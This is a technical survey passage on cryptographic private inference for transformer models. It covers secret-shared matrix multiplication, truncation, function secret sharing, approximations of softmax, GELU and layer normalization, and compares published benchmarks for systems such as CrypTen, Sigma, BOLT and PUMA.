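In replicated multiplication, each of the three parties sends one number per output value. With 64-bit numbers, that is 8 bytes per party and 24 bytes in total. For a matrix product, the parties sum the $n$ terms of each entry before sending anything, so the traffic does not depend on $n$. Replicated multiplication therefore sends data in proportion to the outputs, while Beaver multiplication with opened weights sends data in proportion to the inputs. This makes replicated sharing compare less favorably with Beaver multiplication where a matrix lengthens the vectors, as in the first half of the feed-forward network, and more favorably where it shortens them.

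*LRD-MPC* also uses a three-party protocol called Trio, which moves part of this work into preprocessing. One party sends a matrix the size of the output in advance and does nothing online. The other two each send the other one number per output value, but one of them computes two matrix products while the other computes only one and often has to wait.

The table gives the cost, excluding truncation, of multiplying activations for 128 tokens by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix using 64-bit numbers. All four cases take one round of communication.

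| Method | Online matrix products per party | Online traffic, all parties |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver triple, two parties, weights not yet opened | 2 | 277 MB |
| Beaver triple, two parties, weights already opened | 2 | 8.4 MB |
| Replicated shares, three parties | 2 | 12.6 MB |
| Trio, three parties | 0, 1 and 2 | 8.4 MB |

### Truncating the products

Truncation takes the least work when each party shortens its own share, but this sometimes fails. A decimal example modulo 10,000 shows why. With one digit after the decimal point, 3.2 and 1.5 are stored as 32 and 15. Their product is 480, which truncation should turn into 48, which represents 4.8.

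Suppose A's share of 480 is 3,127 and B's is 7,353. Numbers in the upper half of the range count as negative, so B reads its share as −2,647. Both drop the last digit, giving 312 and −264, which add up to 48. But if the shares are 5,200 and 5,280, the parties read them as −4,800 and −4,720. After truncation they add up to −952, which stands for −95.2. The error arises because the sum of the shares had wrapped around the modulus, and dividing each share separately does not divide the wrap correctly. This happens for 481 of the 10,000 possible values of A's share, which matches the earlier failure rate of roughly $x/Q$.

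Knott and colleagues note that wraps become much more common with more than two parties, so the parties have to correct for them. To do this, they add a random number whose wraps they have counted in advance, in secret-shared form, and open the sum. From this they obtain shares of the number of wraps in the original value and subtract the right multiple. The correction takes a round of communication and still fails with probability $x/Q$. Truncation among five states would therefore need communication, whereas two-party truncation in *CrypTen* does not.

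Local truncation also has a security problem. In the example, A's share ends in 7. If the product were 487, the parties would get 48, and if it were 488, they would get 49, although exact truncation does not give 49 until 490. Where the result changes depends on A's share, which A knows, so A can learn something from the result about the digit that the parties meant to discard. Under the standard definition of security, a party must learn nothing beyond its own input and output. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Yun Li, Yufei Duan and others that local truncation does not meet this definition, and call *CrypTen* insecure for that reason.

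The leak in a single truncation is tiny, and a failed security proof doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way to extract weights. *LRD-MPC* uses a related method, which masks the value before truncating it, and cites a later proof that this is secure under a modified definition. A company might accept that definition, but states that expect a well-funded adversary to study years of recorded messages have more reason to insist on the standard one, despite the extra overhead.

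Gupta and colleagues use exact truncation. The two parties open the value plus a random mask and drop the low bits of the result. The dealer drops the low bits of the mask in advance and shares what is left. Subtracting the truncated mask from the truncated sum gives the answer after two corrections, one for a borrow from the dropped bits and one for wraparound in the masked value. Each correction requires a comparison, which the parties carry out with function secret sharing keys. If they know that the value lies in the middle half of the range, they can detect wraparound from the top bits alone, which makes the key much smaller.

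For $n$-bit numbers with $f$ fractional bits, the general method sends $2(n-f)+4$ bits in three rounds. The formulas in *Sigma* give the following costs for Llama2-7B, with $n = 48$ and $f = 12$.

| Case | Rounds | Traffic per value | Key per value and party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value known to lie in the middle half | 1 | 2 bits | 1,043 bits |
| Any value | 3 | 76 bits | 5,063 bits |

For the matrix product in the previous table, which has 524,288 outputs, the general method would add 5 megabytes of traffic, nearly as much as the 6.3 megabytes for opening the activations at 48 bits. The keys would take about 330 megabytes per party for one matrix and one query. Most of the overhead of exact truncation therefore comes from preprocessing and from moving keys to the GPU.

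### Integers on graphics processors

GPUs run plaintext models quickly because they contain specialized circuits for multiplying matrices of short numbers, usually floating-point numbers with 16 bits or fewer. Shares are long integers, and every bit must be correct because the random upper bits have to cancel when the parties add the shares. *CrypTen* uses the GPU's routines for double-precision floating-point numbers, which represent integers exactly up to $2^{53}$.

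A product of two 64-bit integers would far exceed that limit, hence the four 16-bit pieces mentioned earlier:

$$x = x_0 + 2^{16}x_1 + 2^{32}x_2 + 2^{48}x_3.$$

Multiplying two such numbers gives 16 products of pieces. The product $x_iy_j$ carries the factor $2^{16(i+j)}$, so it is zero modulo $2^{64}$ whenever $i + j$ is 4 or more. This leaves ten products. Each has at most 32 bits, so about two million of them can be added before rounding occurs.

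Using three 22-bit pieces reduces the number of products to six, but each product can have 44 bits, so a sum of more than 512 of them could exceed the limit. The sums in Llama2-7B have 4,096 terms, so the parties would have to break them up. Beaver multiplication requires two matrix products per party, so with the four-piece method each party computes 20 double-precision products in place of one plaintext product. A GPU also takes longer to compute each of these than a 16-bit product.

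Later systems avoid the splitting. According to *LRD-MPC*, the Piranha framework uses integer routines built with NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and runs four times faster than an earlier framework based on floating-point routines. Gupta and colleagues also use CUTLASS for their linear layers. The factor of ten is therefore specific to *CrypTen*'s implementation, and estimates for new systems should not include it. However, the integers are still three to four times as long as the numbers in a plaintext model, and the fastest circuits cannot process them directly.

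### Encrypted matrix multiplication

Parties without a dealer can replace the triples with homomorphic encryption, as Pang and colleagues do in *BOLT*. Each of their ciphertexts has 8,192 slots that hold one number each, and an operation on the ciphertext acts on all the slots at once. The amount of communication and computation depends on how well the client fills the slots.

For 128 tokens, the activations in BERT-base form a matrix with 128 rows and 768 columns. The client packs it column by column, 64 columns to a ciphertext, and sends 12 ciphertexts. Each column of the product is a weighted sum of activation columns, so the server can multiply whole columns at a time. The output for one attention head has 64 columns and fills one more ciphertext. Iron, a two-party system from 2022, needs 56 ciphertexts for the same product because it leaves many slots empty.

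Columns that share a ciphertext sit in different slots, so the server has to rotate them into line before adding them. Rotations are among the slowest operations on ciphertexts. Pang and colleagues add partial results first and then rotate the sums, which reduces the number of rotations for this product from 756 to 43.

*BOLT* makes its largest saving in the two steps of attention where both matrices are hidden. Iron switches to secret sharing for these steps, while *BOLT* multiplies one encrypted matrix by another. The table shows the traffic per layer of BERT-base.

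| Step | Iron | BOLT |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values, then queries times keys | 4,844 MB | 7 MB |
| Softmax output times values | 4,918 MB | 10 MB |
| Output matrix of attention | 48 MB | 5 MB |
| First feed-forward matrix | 95 MB | 9 MB |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 95 MB | 14 MB |

The Iron figures come from a reimplementation by Pang and colleagues, who confirmed its performance with Iron's developers. The saving is relative to a system that also works without a dealer. With a dealer and opened weights, two parties could do the first step by opening the activations, queries and keys once each, which takes 4.7 megabytes at 64 bits, not counting truncation. Encryption thus removes the need for a dealer without adding much online traffic, but it requires far more computation.

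*BOLT* cuts Iron's traffic for the first step by a factor of 686, but the time this saves depends on the network. On a connection of 3 gigabits per second, *BOLT* needed 54 seconds for the step across all 12 layers and Iron needed 122, so *BOLT* was only 2.3 times faster. At 100 megabits per second with a round trip of 40 milliseconds, *BOLT* took 56 seconds and Iron took 2,558. The network barely affects *BOLT*'s time because the server spends nearly all of it computing on ciphertexts. These times are for a server that can read the weights.

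### Fusing neighbouring operations

Once the multiplications need so little traffic, the steps between them account for most of it. A system like *BOLT* has to turn ciphertexts into shares after a matrix product, truncate the shares, and encrypt them again for the next product. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Layer Barrier* that these conversions and truncations made up over 80 percent of the traffic in the client-server system BumbleBee.

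Their own system, BLB, keeps the data encrypted for longer. Layer normalization ends by multiplying by one parameter and adding another. A matrix product follows, and then GELU, which begins with more multiplications because BLB approximates it with polynomials. The server can compute this whole chain on ciphertexts without returning to shares. BLB divides each transformer layer into five such blocks. Keeping the data encrypted within each block removes all the traffic for truncation and 55 percent of the traffic for conversion between ciphertexts and shares.

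Longer chains need larger ciphertexts in the encryption scheme that *BOLT* uses, because each squaring doubles the number of fraction bits. BLB uses another scheme, CKKS, which can drop the surplus bits without decrypting the ciphertext. For one of the five blocks, this reduces the ciphertext numbers from 1,400 bits to 400. To convert the result from CKKS back to shares, the server must hide it under a random mask before the client decrypts it. Xu and colleagues found that an earlier conversion protocol, which other systems had adopted, drew its masks from too narrow a range and could reveal the leading bits of the weights. They replaced it with one that uses uniformly random masks.

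All three systems ran BERT-base with 128 tokens on the same machines, with and without a GPU for the encrypted arithmetic. Times are in minutes.

| System | Traffic | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms: CPU | 1 Gbps, 0.3 ms: GPU | 100 Mbps, 80 ms: CPU | 100 Mbps, 80 ms: GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 63.6 GB | 22.1 | 15.5 | 130.0 | 122.7 |
| BumbleBee | 5.8 GB | 5.0 | 4.3 | 22.1 | 21.3 |
| BLB | 3.0 GB | 6.1 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 13.2 |

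Xu and colleagues claim a 21-fold reduction in traffic compared with *BOLT*. Much of it comes from a newer form of oblivious transfer, which BumbleBee also uses. When BLB and *BOLT* use the same form, the reduction is about fourfold. Compared with BumbleBee, it is about twofold. On a fast network without a GPU, BLB is slower than BumbleBee because computing on ciphertexts through a longer chain takes more work. Fusion is worthwhile when the network is slow or the server has a GPU. Like *BOLT*, BLB relies on a server that can read the weights.

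### Factoring the weight matrices

*LRD-MPC* reduces the arithmetic instead, and its method also works when the weights are secret-shared. It approximates an $n \times o$ weight matrix by the product of two thinner matrices, $n \times r$ and $r \times o$. This reduces the number of multiplications from $mno$ to $mr(n+o)$ if $r < no/(n+o)$. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix in BERT-large, setting $r = 256$ halves the number.

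Two products in a row need two multiplication rounds and two truncations. The parties can skip the first truncation and drop twice as many bits after the second product, without extra overhead. They can also send data for the second product while still computing the first. On BERT-large, over a 5 Gbps connection with a 35-millisecond round trip, the complete method ran 33 percent faster than using the full matrices with three parties and 22 percent faster with the $n$-party protocol. It also needed 55 percent fewer Beaver triples and 34 percent less GPU power in the $n$-party case.

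If the masked weights are already open, factoring increases the online traffic, because the parties also have to open the intermediate result. In the 1,024 × 1,024 example, this adds a quarter to the number of opened activations. Skipping a truncation also requires spare bits. *LRD-MPC* uses only 5 fraction bits, so the product of three factors has 15 fraction bits. With the 18 fraction bits in *PUMA*, the product would have 54, leaving 10 of the 64 bits for the sign and the whole-number part.

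Factoring also changes the model. Accuracy on BERT-large fell by more than ten percentage points from 96 percent. Factoring caused nearly all of the drop, and the skipped truncations caused only 0.32 points. Earlier work on plaintext models recovered such losses by training the factored model further. The owners of a shared model would have to do that before splitting the weights, or train under MPC, which takes far more computation than inference.

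## Computing softmax, GELU and layer normalization on shares

The parties can add shares without communicating and multiply them in one round, so they can compute any polynomial of a secret number. They have to approximate the exponentials, divisions and square roots in softmax, GELU and layer normalization with chains of multiplications. An approximation is usually accurate only within a limited range, so the right formula depends on where the secret number lies, which the parties must not learn. They therefore compute every formula, multiply each result by a secret-shared bit that is 1 for the right formula and 0 for the others, and add the products.

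*SecFormer* lists the communication these operations need with two parties and a dealer, using 64-bit numbers. Here $t$ is the number of Newton iterations, which are repeated corrections of a first guess.

| Operation | Rounds | Traffic, both parties |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 1 | 128 bits |
| Multiplication | 1 | 256 bits |
| Comparison | 7 | 3,456 bits |
| Exponential | 8 | 1,024 bits |
| Square root | 9 + 3$t$ | 6,400 bits |
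| Reciprocal | 16 + 2$t$ | 10,368 bits |

### Comparing two secret numbers

To test whether $x$ is smaller than $y$, the parties subtract $y$ from $x$ and determine the sign of the result, which is its top bit. Neither party can read this bit off its own share. In four-bit numbers, for example, 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1, so −3 has the code 13, or 1101 in binary. If A holds 6 (0110) and B holds 7 (0111), both shares have a top bit of 0, but their sum has a top bit of 1. The lower three bits, 110 and 111, add up to more than fits in three bits, so a 1 carries into the top position. That carry depends on all the lower bits of both shares.

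*MPCFormer* describes how *CrypTen* handles this for 64-bit numbers:

1. Each party turns every bit of its share into two bits, one for itself and one for the other party, whose "exclusive or" is the original bit. With a common random seed, this takes no messages. On these binary shares, "exclusive or" is free, like addition, and "and" takes one round, like multiplication.
2. The parties add the two binary numbers. For each position, they work out whether it produces a carry and whether it would pass on a carry from the right. They then merge neighbouring positions into blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Six rounds are enough to cover all 64 bits.
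3. The sign is now one bit in binary shares. The parties convert it back to additive shares, so that they can multiply other numbers by it. This takes one round.

Whatever depends on the result has to wait for all seven rounds, and each comparison sends 13.5 times as much data as a multiplication.

### Comparing with function secret sharing

A dealer can eliminate most of these rounds by preparing the comparison in advance. Suppose the parties want to test whether a number modulo 10 is negative, with 5 to 9 standing for −5 to −1. The dealer picks a random mask for the input, say 6, and another for the answer, say 1. If the secret is 8, which stands for −2, the parties know only the masked input, $8 + 6 = 14$, which is 4 modulo 10. The dealer has already written down the right answer for every possible masked input (1 for negative), flipped it because the answer mask is 1, and split the result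 into two bits.

| Masked input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B's bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each party has only its own row, which looks random. Each looks up position 4 in its row and finds a 1. They exchange these bits and combine them to get 0, the masked answer. Neither knows that the mask flips it to 1. They use the 0 directly as the masked input to the next operation, which the dealer has prepared with the same mask.

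For 50-bit numbers, the rows would have about $10^{15}$ entries. Function secret sharing replaces each row with a short key from which a party can compute any entry it needs. Gupta and colleagues build these keys from a point function, which is 1 at one secret position and 0 everywhere else. A party expands a random seed down a binary tree, one level for each bit of the input, and the key contains about 129 bits of corrections for most levels. The key's length therefore depends on the number of bits, not the number of entries. By their formula, testing the sign of a 50-bit number takes a key of 709 bytes per party. In the online phase, each party sends one bit in one round.

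The parties can also use a point function to read a public table at a secret position. Each party expands its key into one bit per table entry and uses the bits to add up the entries, so the work is proportional to the size of the table. A table with an entry for every 50-bit input would be too large, so *Sigma* has to reduce each nonlinear function to a small table.

### Softmax

To find the largest score in a row, the parties compare scores in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one remains. A row of 128 scores takes 127 comparisons in seven levels, with a multiplication after each comparison to select the larger number. Based on the figures in *SecFormer*, finding the maximum takes 56 rounds and 59 kilobytes of traffic. The 128 exponentials take 8 rounds and 16 kilobytes. All the rows in a layer can share these rounds, but each row adds to the traffic.

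With function secret sharing, Gupta and colleagues need two rounds per level, or 14 for the whole tournament. They also save work in text-generating models by leaving masked scores out of the maximum and the exponential. Softmax over 128 tokens used 0.13 gigabytes of traffic in GPT-2 and 0.26 in BERT-base, which evaluates the same number of softmaxes.

For the exponential, Dong and colleagues use

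$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{2^t}\right)^{2^t}.$$

With $t = 5$, the parties divide $x$ by 32, add 1 and square the result five times. For $x = -1$, this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. For $x = -4$, it gives 0.0139 instead of 0.0183, so the relative error is large even though the absolute error is small. Eight squarings would give 0.0177 but would take three more rounds. Dong and colleagues chose five by experiment.

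The parties also set the result to zero for any $x$ below −14, because $e^{-14}$ is smaller than the smallest step of a number with 18 fraction bits. This takes one more comparison per score, but the formula would be unusable without it. At $x = -70$, for example, they would compute the 32nd power of −1.19, which is about 244 instead of zero. Very negative scores are common, because models hide later tokens by adding a large negative number to their scores.

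The last step divides each exponential by their sum $z$. To compute $1/z$, the parties start from a guess $y$ and repeatedly replace it with $y(2 - zy)$. For $z = 3$ and a first guess of 0.3, the next values are 0.33 and 0.3333. Each iteration takes two sequential multiplications. Most of the remaining rounds go into finding a first guess close enough for the iterations to converge. Dividing all 128 exponentials separately would require sending 166 kilobytes. Dong and colleagues instead compute $1/z$ once and multiply each exponential by it, which would take 5.4 kilobytes at the same rates.

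Pang and colleagues compute the exponential with fewer multiplications by writing $x = -z\ln 2 + p$, where $z$ is now a whole number and $p$ lies between $-\ln 2$ and 0. Then $e^x$ is $e^p$ divided by $2^z$, and a quadratic is accurate enough for the short range of $p$:

$$e^p \approx 0.3585\,(p + 1.353)^2 + 0.344.$$

For $x = -4$, $z$ is 5 and $p$ is −0.534. The quadratic gives 0.5843, and dividing by $2^5 = 32$ gives 0.01826, within 0.3 percent of the right value. Because $z$ is secret, the parties cannot directly shift the number by $z$ places. They have to go through the bits of $z$ and choose between the shifted and unshifted number for each bit. Pang and colleagues report an average error of one millionth for inputs from −1,000 to −0.001. That average makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the correct result is zero at their precision for about 99 percent of this range.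 *CryptoGen* (2026), a system for generating text, still uses this kind of exponential.

Gupta and colleagues read the exponential from tables. With 12 fraction bits, $e^{-x}$ rounds to zero for $x$ of 16 or more, so 16 bits cover every input that matters. They use two tables with 256 entries each, one for the upper eight bits and one for the lower eight, and multiply the results. For $x = 4.03$, the tables supply $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-0.03}$. Using two tables takes about a hundredth of the computation of a single table with 65,536 entries. They also read the reciprocal of the sum from a table. The largest score always contributes $e^0 = 1$, so the sum of 128 exponentials lies between 1 and 128, and 16,384 entries are enough.

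### GELU and SiLU

A model evaluates its activation function far more often than softmax: 4.7 million times for 128 tokens in BERT-base. Older protocols built GELU from general-purpose exponentials and reciprocals. Dong and colleagues instead fit polynomials only to the curved part in the middle (coefficients rounded):

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \approx \begin{cases} 0 & x < -4 \\ -0.0110x^3 - 0.1181x^2 - 0.4223x - 0.5054 & -4 \le x < -1.95 \\ 0.0018x^6 - 0.0377x^4 + 0.3603x^2 + 0.5x + 0.0085 & -1.95 \le x \le 3 \\ x & x > 3 \end{cases}$$

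The parties compare $x$ with −4, −1.95 and 3 at the same time. They compute $x^2$, then $x^3$ and $x^4$, and then $x^6$. The coefficients are public, so evaluating both polynomials needs no further multiplications of secrets. The parties then multiply each piece by its secret-shared 0 or 1 and add the results.

Dong and colleagues report that their polynomial approximates GELU with a mean error below 0.0017 and a maximum error below 0.0141. The stated maximum is slightly too low, since at $x = 3$ the polynomial gives 3.016 and GELU is 2.996, an error of about 0.02. Such errors hardly affected the three BERT-type models they tested, whose scores on three language tasks all stayed within 0.011 of the plaintext scores.

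Pang and colleagues use a symmetry in GELU to reduce the number of comparisons and multiplications. GELU is the sum of $x/2$ and a function that has the same value for $x$ and $-x$. They approximate this symmetric function with a fourth-degree polynomial in $|x|$ when $|x|$ is at most 2.7. For larger $|x|$, they return $x$ if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Computing $|x|$ already produces a secret-shared sign, so selecting the right piece takes only one more comparison, of $|x|$ with 2.7. They also rearrange the polynomial so that it needs two multiplications instead of the usual three. The first computes a quadratic in $|x|$, and the second multiplies two such quadratics.

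Gupta and colleagues use no polynomial. They start from ReLU, a simpler activation function that returns $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and subtract a correction:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \delta(x).$$

GELU is ReLU minus a correction that depends only on $|x|$. At $x = 1$, ReLU is 1 and the correction is 0.159, so GELU is 0.841. At $x = -1$, ReLU is 0 and the correction is again 0.159, so GELU is −0.159. The correction is practically zero when $|x|$ exceeds 4, so a table only needs to cover smaller values. With six fraction bits, that takes $4 \times 64 = 256$ entries.

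| System | Middle part of GELU | Comparisons | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PUMA* | Third- and sixth-degree polynomials | 3 | Mean 0.0017, maximum 0.014 |
| *BOLT* | Fourth-degree polynomial in the absolute value | 2 | Mean 0.0010 |
| *Sigma* | 256-entry table | 2 on a CPU, 3 on a GPU | Maximum 0.0076 |

The error for *Sigma* comes from testing every possible input between −4 and 4.

On a GPU, *Sigma* uses one more comparison because computation is not the bottleneck there. All three comparisons test the same number shifted by different constants, so they can share one key. This version needs 5 rounds instead of 7, and its keys are 1.8 times smaller. Evaluating a million GELUs took 70 milliseconds, of which 34 went to copying keys to the GPU, 20 to communication and 16 to computation. In the CPU version, each SiLU needs a 1.46-kilobyte key, so the 45 million SiLUs in a 128-token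 pass of Llama2-7B would need about 66 gigabytes of keys.

SiLU is harder to approximate than GELU because it flattens out more slowly. At $x = -4$, GELU is −0.0001 and SiLU is −0.072. Gupta and colleagues use a table of 1,024 entries for SiLU, four times as many as for GELU. *FESC* (2026), a proposal for private inference on long texts, fits a polynomial to its version of SiLU up to a threshold of 4 and reports a maximum error of 0.072. Raising the degree from four to six did not reduce the error. It equals the value that the approximation cuts off at the threshold, so only a wider range would reduce it.

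These methods all find the interval that contains the input and then apply a simple formula. *SecMoE* (2026) uses a quadratic for each interval and finds the right interval with parallel comparisons. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) is a compiler that applies the same approach using function secret sharing. For any function of a single number, it generates one key for all the comparisons and another for retrieving the coefficients of the right interval. The size of the keys must not depend on the mask, or a party could learn something about the mask from the length of its key. Inference was 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than with *Sigma*, and the keys were 20 to 24 percent smaller. The compiler does not cover the maximum in softmax, which depends on many numbers. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public by default, but its method also works with secret-shared linear layers.

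### Layer normalization

For layer normalization, *CrypTen* computes the square root of the variance $v$, takes its reciprocal, and then multiplies. Dong and colleagues point out that computing $1/\sqrt{v}$ directly takes about as much work as computing $\sqrt{v}$, so the separate reciprocal step is unnecessary. They compute $1/\sqrt{v}$ once per vector and multiply all the entries by it.

BERT-base needs only 3,072 reciprocal square roots for 128 tokens, two per token in each of 12 layers. But each one requires a long chain of steps, which takes as many rounds for a few numbers as for many. In *BOLT*, normalization takes 220 rounds and 0.6 gigabytes per layer, while GELU takes 88 rounds and 1.5 gigabytes. Normalization therefore matters more when the parties are far apart.

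*SecFormer* uses Goldschmidt's method, which needs no elaborate first guess. To find $1/\sqrt{q}$, the parties start with $p = 1$ and repeat

$$m = \frac{3 - q}{2}, \qquad p \leftarrow p\,m, \qquad q \leftarrow q\,m^2.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, $p$ approaches the answer. For $q = 0.25$, the successive values of $p$ are 1.375, 1.738, 1.951, 1.998 and 2.000. The method converges only if $q$ starts between 0 and 3, so *SecFormer* first divides the variance by a public constant that should bring it between 0.001 and 2.99. Near the lower end, each iteration multiplies $q$ by at most 2.25, so $q$ needs eight or nine iterations to get close to 1. *SecFormer* always runs 11, which take about 22 rounds. With this method, it computed the reciprocal square root 4.2 times faster than *CrypTen*.

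Someone has to choose the constant based on typical variances in the model, which is easy before the weights are split. *FESC* also needs this kind of calibration. It divides the expected range of variances into eight intervals, each with a public first guess, and then needs only one Newton iteration.

Gupta and colleagues again use a table, but the variance has no useful upper or lower limit, so they cannot restrict the table's input to a short range. Instead, they convert the variance to a 13-bit floating-point number, which covers a wide range with few bits, and look up the result in a table of 8,192 entries.

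Which of the three functions is hardest depends on the cryptography. Das and colleagues note that GELU generates the most traffic under MPC but is relatively easy under homomorphic encryption, where a short polynomial is enough. Layer normalization is the hardest under homomorphic encryption because its reciprocal square root requires the longest chain of multiplications.

### Replacing the functions and retraining

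The alternative is to change the model. *MPCFormer* replaces GELU with a quadratic, called Quad, and softmax with a ratio of squares, called 2Quad:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \to 0.125x^2 + 0.25x + 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i \to \frac{(x_i + c)^2}{\sum_j (x_j + c)^2}.$$

Neither Quad nor 2Quad closely approximates the function it replaces. At $x = -4$, Quad gives 1.5, while GELU gives roughly 0. For scores of 2, 0 and −2, softmax gives weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while 2Quad with $c = 5$, the value used in the experiments, gives 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11. With that $c$, a score of −12 would get as much weight as a score of 2. But 2Quad needs no maximum or exponential, and Quad needs only one squaring.

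A model with these functions has to be retrained. *MPCFormer* does this by knowledge distillation. The modified model, called the student, starts with the weights of the original, called the teacher. Training then brings the student's embeddings, attention matrices, layer outputs and final predictions closer to the teacher's on examples of the task. On film reviews of 512 tokens, the modified BERT-base ran 5.3 times faster and its accuracy fell from 94.1 to 93.9 percent. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, with 128 tokens, it ran 2.2 times faster and its average score fell from 82.8 to 80.3. Retraining without a teacher reached only 60.9.

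The losses were larger on tasks with little training data. On RTE, which has 2,500 examples, the score fell from 69.7 to 64.9. Pang and colleagues cite such losses as a reason to use approximations that stay close to the original functions. They also retrain their models, but only to adjust them to fixed-point numbers and small approximation errors.

Dong and colleagues object that *MPCFormer* did not implement layer normalization and instead used batch normalization to estimate the run time. Batch normalization uses fixed averages from training, so it needs no reciprocal square root during inference. When Dong and colleagues made the same swap in an ordinary BERT-base, its score on the grammar task CoLA fell from 0.616 to −0.020, no better than guessing. *MPCFormer* measured accuracy on plaintext models and speed in *CrypTen*, so if the objection is right, its accuracy and speed results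 come from different computations.

The timings in *SecFormer*, which include layer normalization and cover the same model and text length, support the objection. *CrypTen* took 71.1 seconds for the original BERT-base and 18.6 for *MPCFormer*'s version, a speedup of 3.8. Without the 6.6 and 6.5 seconds spent on normalization, the speedup is 5.3, as *MPCFormer* reported.

*SecFormer* replaces only softmax. It keeps GELU and approximates its error function with seven sine terms. Computing a sine takes one round, because the parties can open the masked angle and apply the sine addition formula to values the dealer has shared. The table gives average scores on five GLUE tasks and run times for 512 tokens.

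| Version | BERT-base score | BERT-base time | BERT-large score | BERT-large time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original functions, *PUMA*'s approximations | 79.7 | 69.7 s | 82.1 | 140.0 s |
| *MPCFormer* (Quad and 2Quad) | 75.4 | 18.6 s | 56.1 | 37.8 s |
| *SecFormer* (GELU and 2Quad) | 78.8 | 19.5 s | 80.8 | 39.1 s |

Most of the speedup comes from replacing softmax, which cut its time in BERT-base from 42 seconds to 1.4. An accurate GELU took only 8 seconds. The collapse of BERT-large to 56.1 is weak evidence about *MPCFormer* as published, because its BERT-large experiments replaced the exponential with ReLU rather than using 2Quad. That version stayed within 0.7 points of the original on four tasks and ran twice as fast. The first row is a reimplementation of *PUMA*'s formulas in *CrypTen*, whereas *PUMA* itself uses three parties.

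*EncFormer* (2026) replaces softmax and normalization with versions that use fixed public scales. It reports seven rounds per layer: three for the softmax replacement, four for GELU and none for normalization. Its GELU comes from *BOLT*, yet Pang and colleagues count 88 rounds for that same GELU. *EncFormer* moves some of the work to homomorphic encryption, but the two papers probably also count rounds differently.

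Das and colleagues observe that many reported speedups in private inference come from changing the nonlinear functions rather than from better protocols. A better protocol can make these changes unnecessary. Gupta and colleagues ran unmodified models 6.4 times faster than *MPCFormer* ran its modified ones. The speedup from changing a function therefore applies only to the protocol on which it was measured, and it should be smaller in a system that already computes softmax efficiently.

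It is also unclear how well substitution works for large language models. *MPCFormer* and *SecFormer* tested only BERT-type classifiers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at that scale. Distillation on a single task is a poor fit for a general-purpose model, which would have to keep all its abilities.

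### Retraining a model that nobody holds

States that have already split a model would have to run both teacher and student on shares to distill it, because none of them has the teacher's weights. For RTE, *MPCFormer* went through the 2,500 examples 50 times, or 125,000 passes through the student. *CrypTen* takes 21.6 seconds to run the original BERT-base on 128 tokens, according to Gupta and colleagues, so the modified version should take about 10. The forward passes alone would last two weeks if the parties ran them one at a time. *MPCFormer* found that 5 percent of the examples worked almost as well for small tasks, which would reduce this to less than a day. Retraining a classifier with 110 million weights on shares is therefore slow but conceivable.

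Weight updates are a bigger problem. Adam, a common training method, needs an inverse square root for every weight it updates. For BERT-base, that means 110 million per update, compared with 3,072 for an entire inference. *SecFormer* lists 6,400 bits of communication for a square root, so each update would require sending 88 gigabytes. A simpler training method would avoid this but might train the model less well.

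*VeilTune* (2026) trains on shares, but in an easier setting, where the model's own weights are public and only a small set of added weights is secret. Even so, the parties also have to compute the derivative of every nonlinear function, and standard approximations failed because training produced values outside their accurate range. Such an error distorts every later update during training, whereas during inference it spoils only one answer. States would also need secret-shared weights in every matrix multiplication, which would add further overhead.

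As with factoring the weight matrices, the practical time to replace the functions is before splitting the weights. The states would then have to make sure the trainer deletes the original model, since anyone who kept it could run it without the others. They would also have to repeat any safety tests, because the student is a different model. When *MPCFormer* compared teacher and student under attacks that alter the input text, one attack succeeded 91 percent of the time against the student and 88 percent against the teacher, and another succeeded 51 percent of the time against the student and 55 percent against the teacher. For a model that is already split, the states can only use methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as those in *PUMA* and *Sigma*.

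## Reading the published measurements

The table below collects the main end-to-end results for single queries on fast local networks. Gupta and colleagues measured *CrypTen* and their own system, *Sigma*, and Dong and colleagues measured *PUMA*. For *BOLT*, the traffic comes from Pang and colleagues and the run time from a rerun by Ma and colleagues, who also measured *FuseFSS*. A dash marks a missing figure.

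| System and model | Prompt (tokens) | Parties | Security | Hardware per party | Bandwidth, round trip | Time | Traffic | Includes preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CrypTen*, BERT-base | 128 | 2 and dealer | Semi-honest, local truncation | A6000 GPU | 9.4 Gbps, 0.05 ms | 21.6 s | 8.3 GB | No |
| *CrypTen*, Llama2-7B | 128 | 2 and dealer | Semi-honest, local truncation | A6000 GPU | 9.4 Gbps, 0.05 ms | Out of GPU memory | – | – |
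| *Sigma*, BERT-base | 128 | 2 and dealer | Semi-honest | A6000 GPU | 9.4 Gbps, 0.05 ms | 1.7 s | 1.0 GB | No |
| *Sigma*, Llama2-7B | 128 | 2 and dealer | Semi-honest | A6000 GPU | 9.4 Gbps, 0.05 ms | 23.1 s | 12.1 GB | No |
| *Sigma*, Llama2-13B | 128 | 2 and dealer | Semi-honest | A6000 GPU | 9.4 Gbps, 0.05 ms | 37.6 s | 18.9 GB | No |
| *FuseFSS*, LLaMA-7B | 64 | 2 and dealer | Semi-honest | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | Fast local link | 8.9 s | – | No |
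| *PUMA*, BERT-base | 128 | 3 | Semi-honest | 32 virtual CPU cores | 5 Gbps, 1 ms | 33.9 s | 10.8 GB | None needed |
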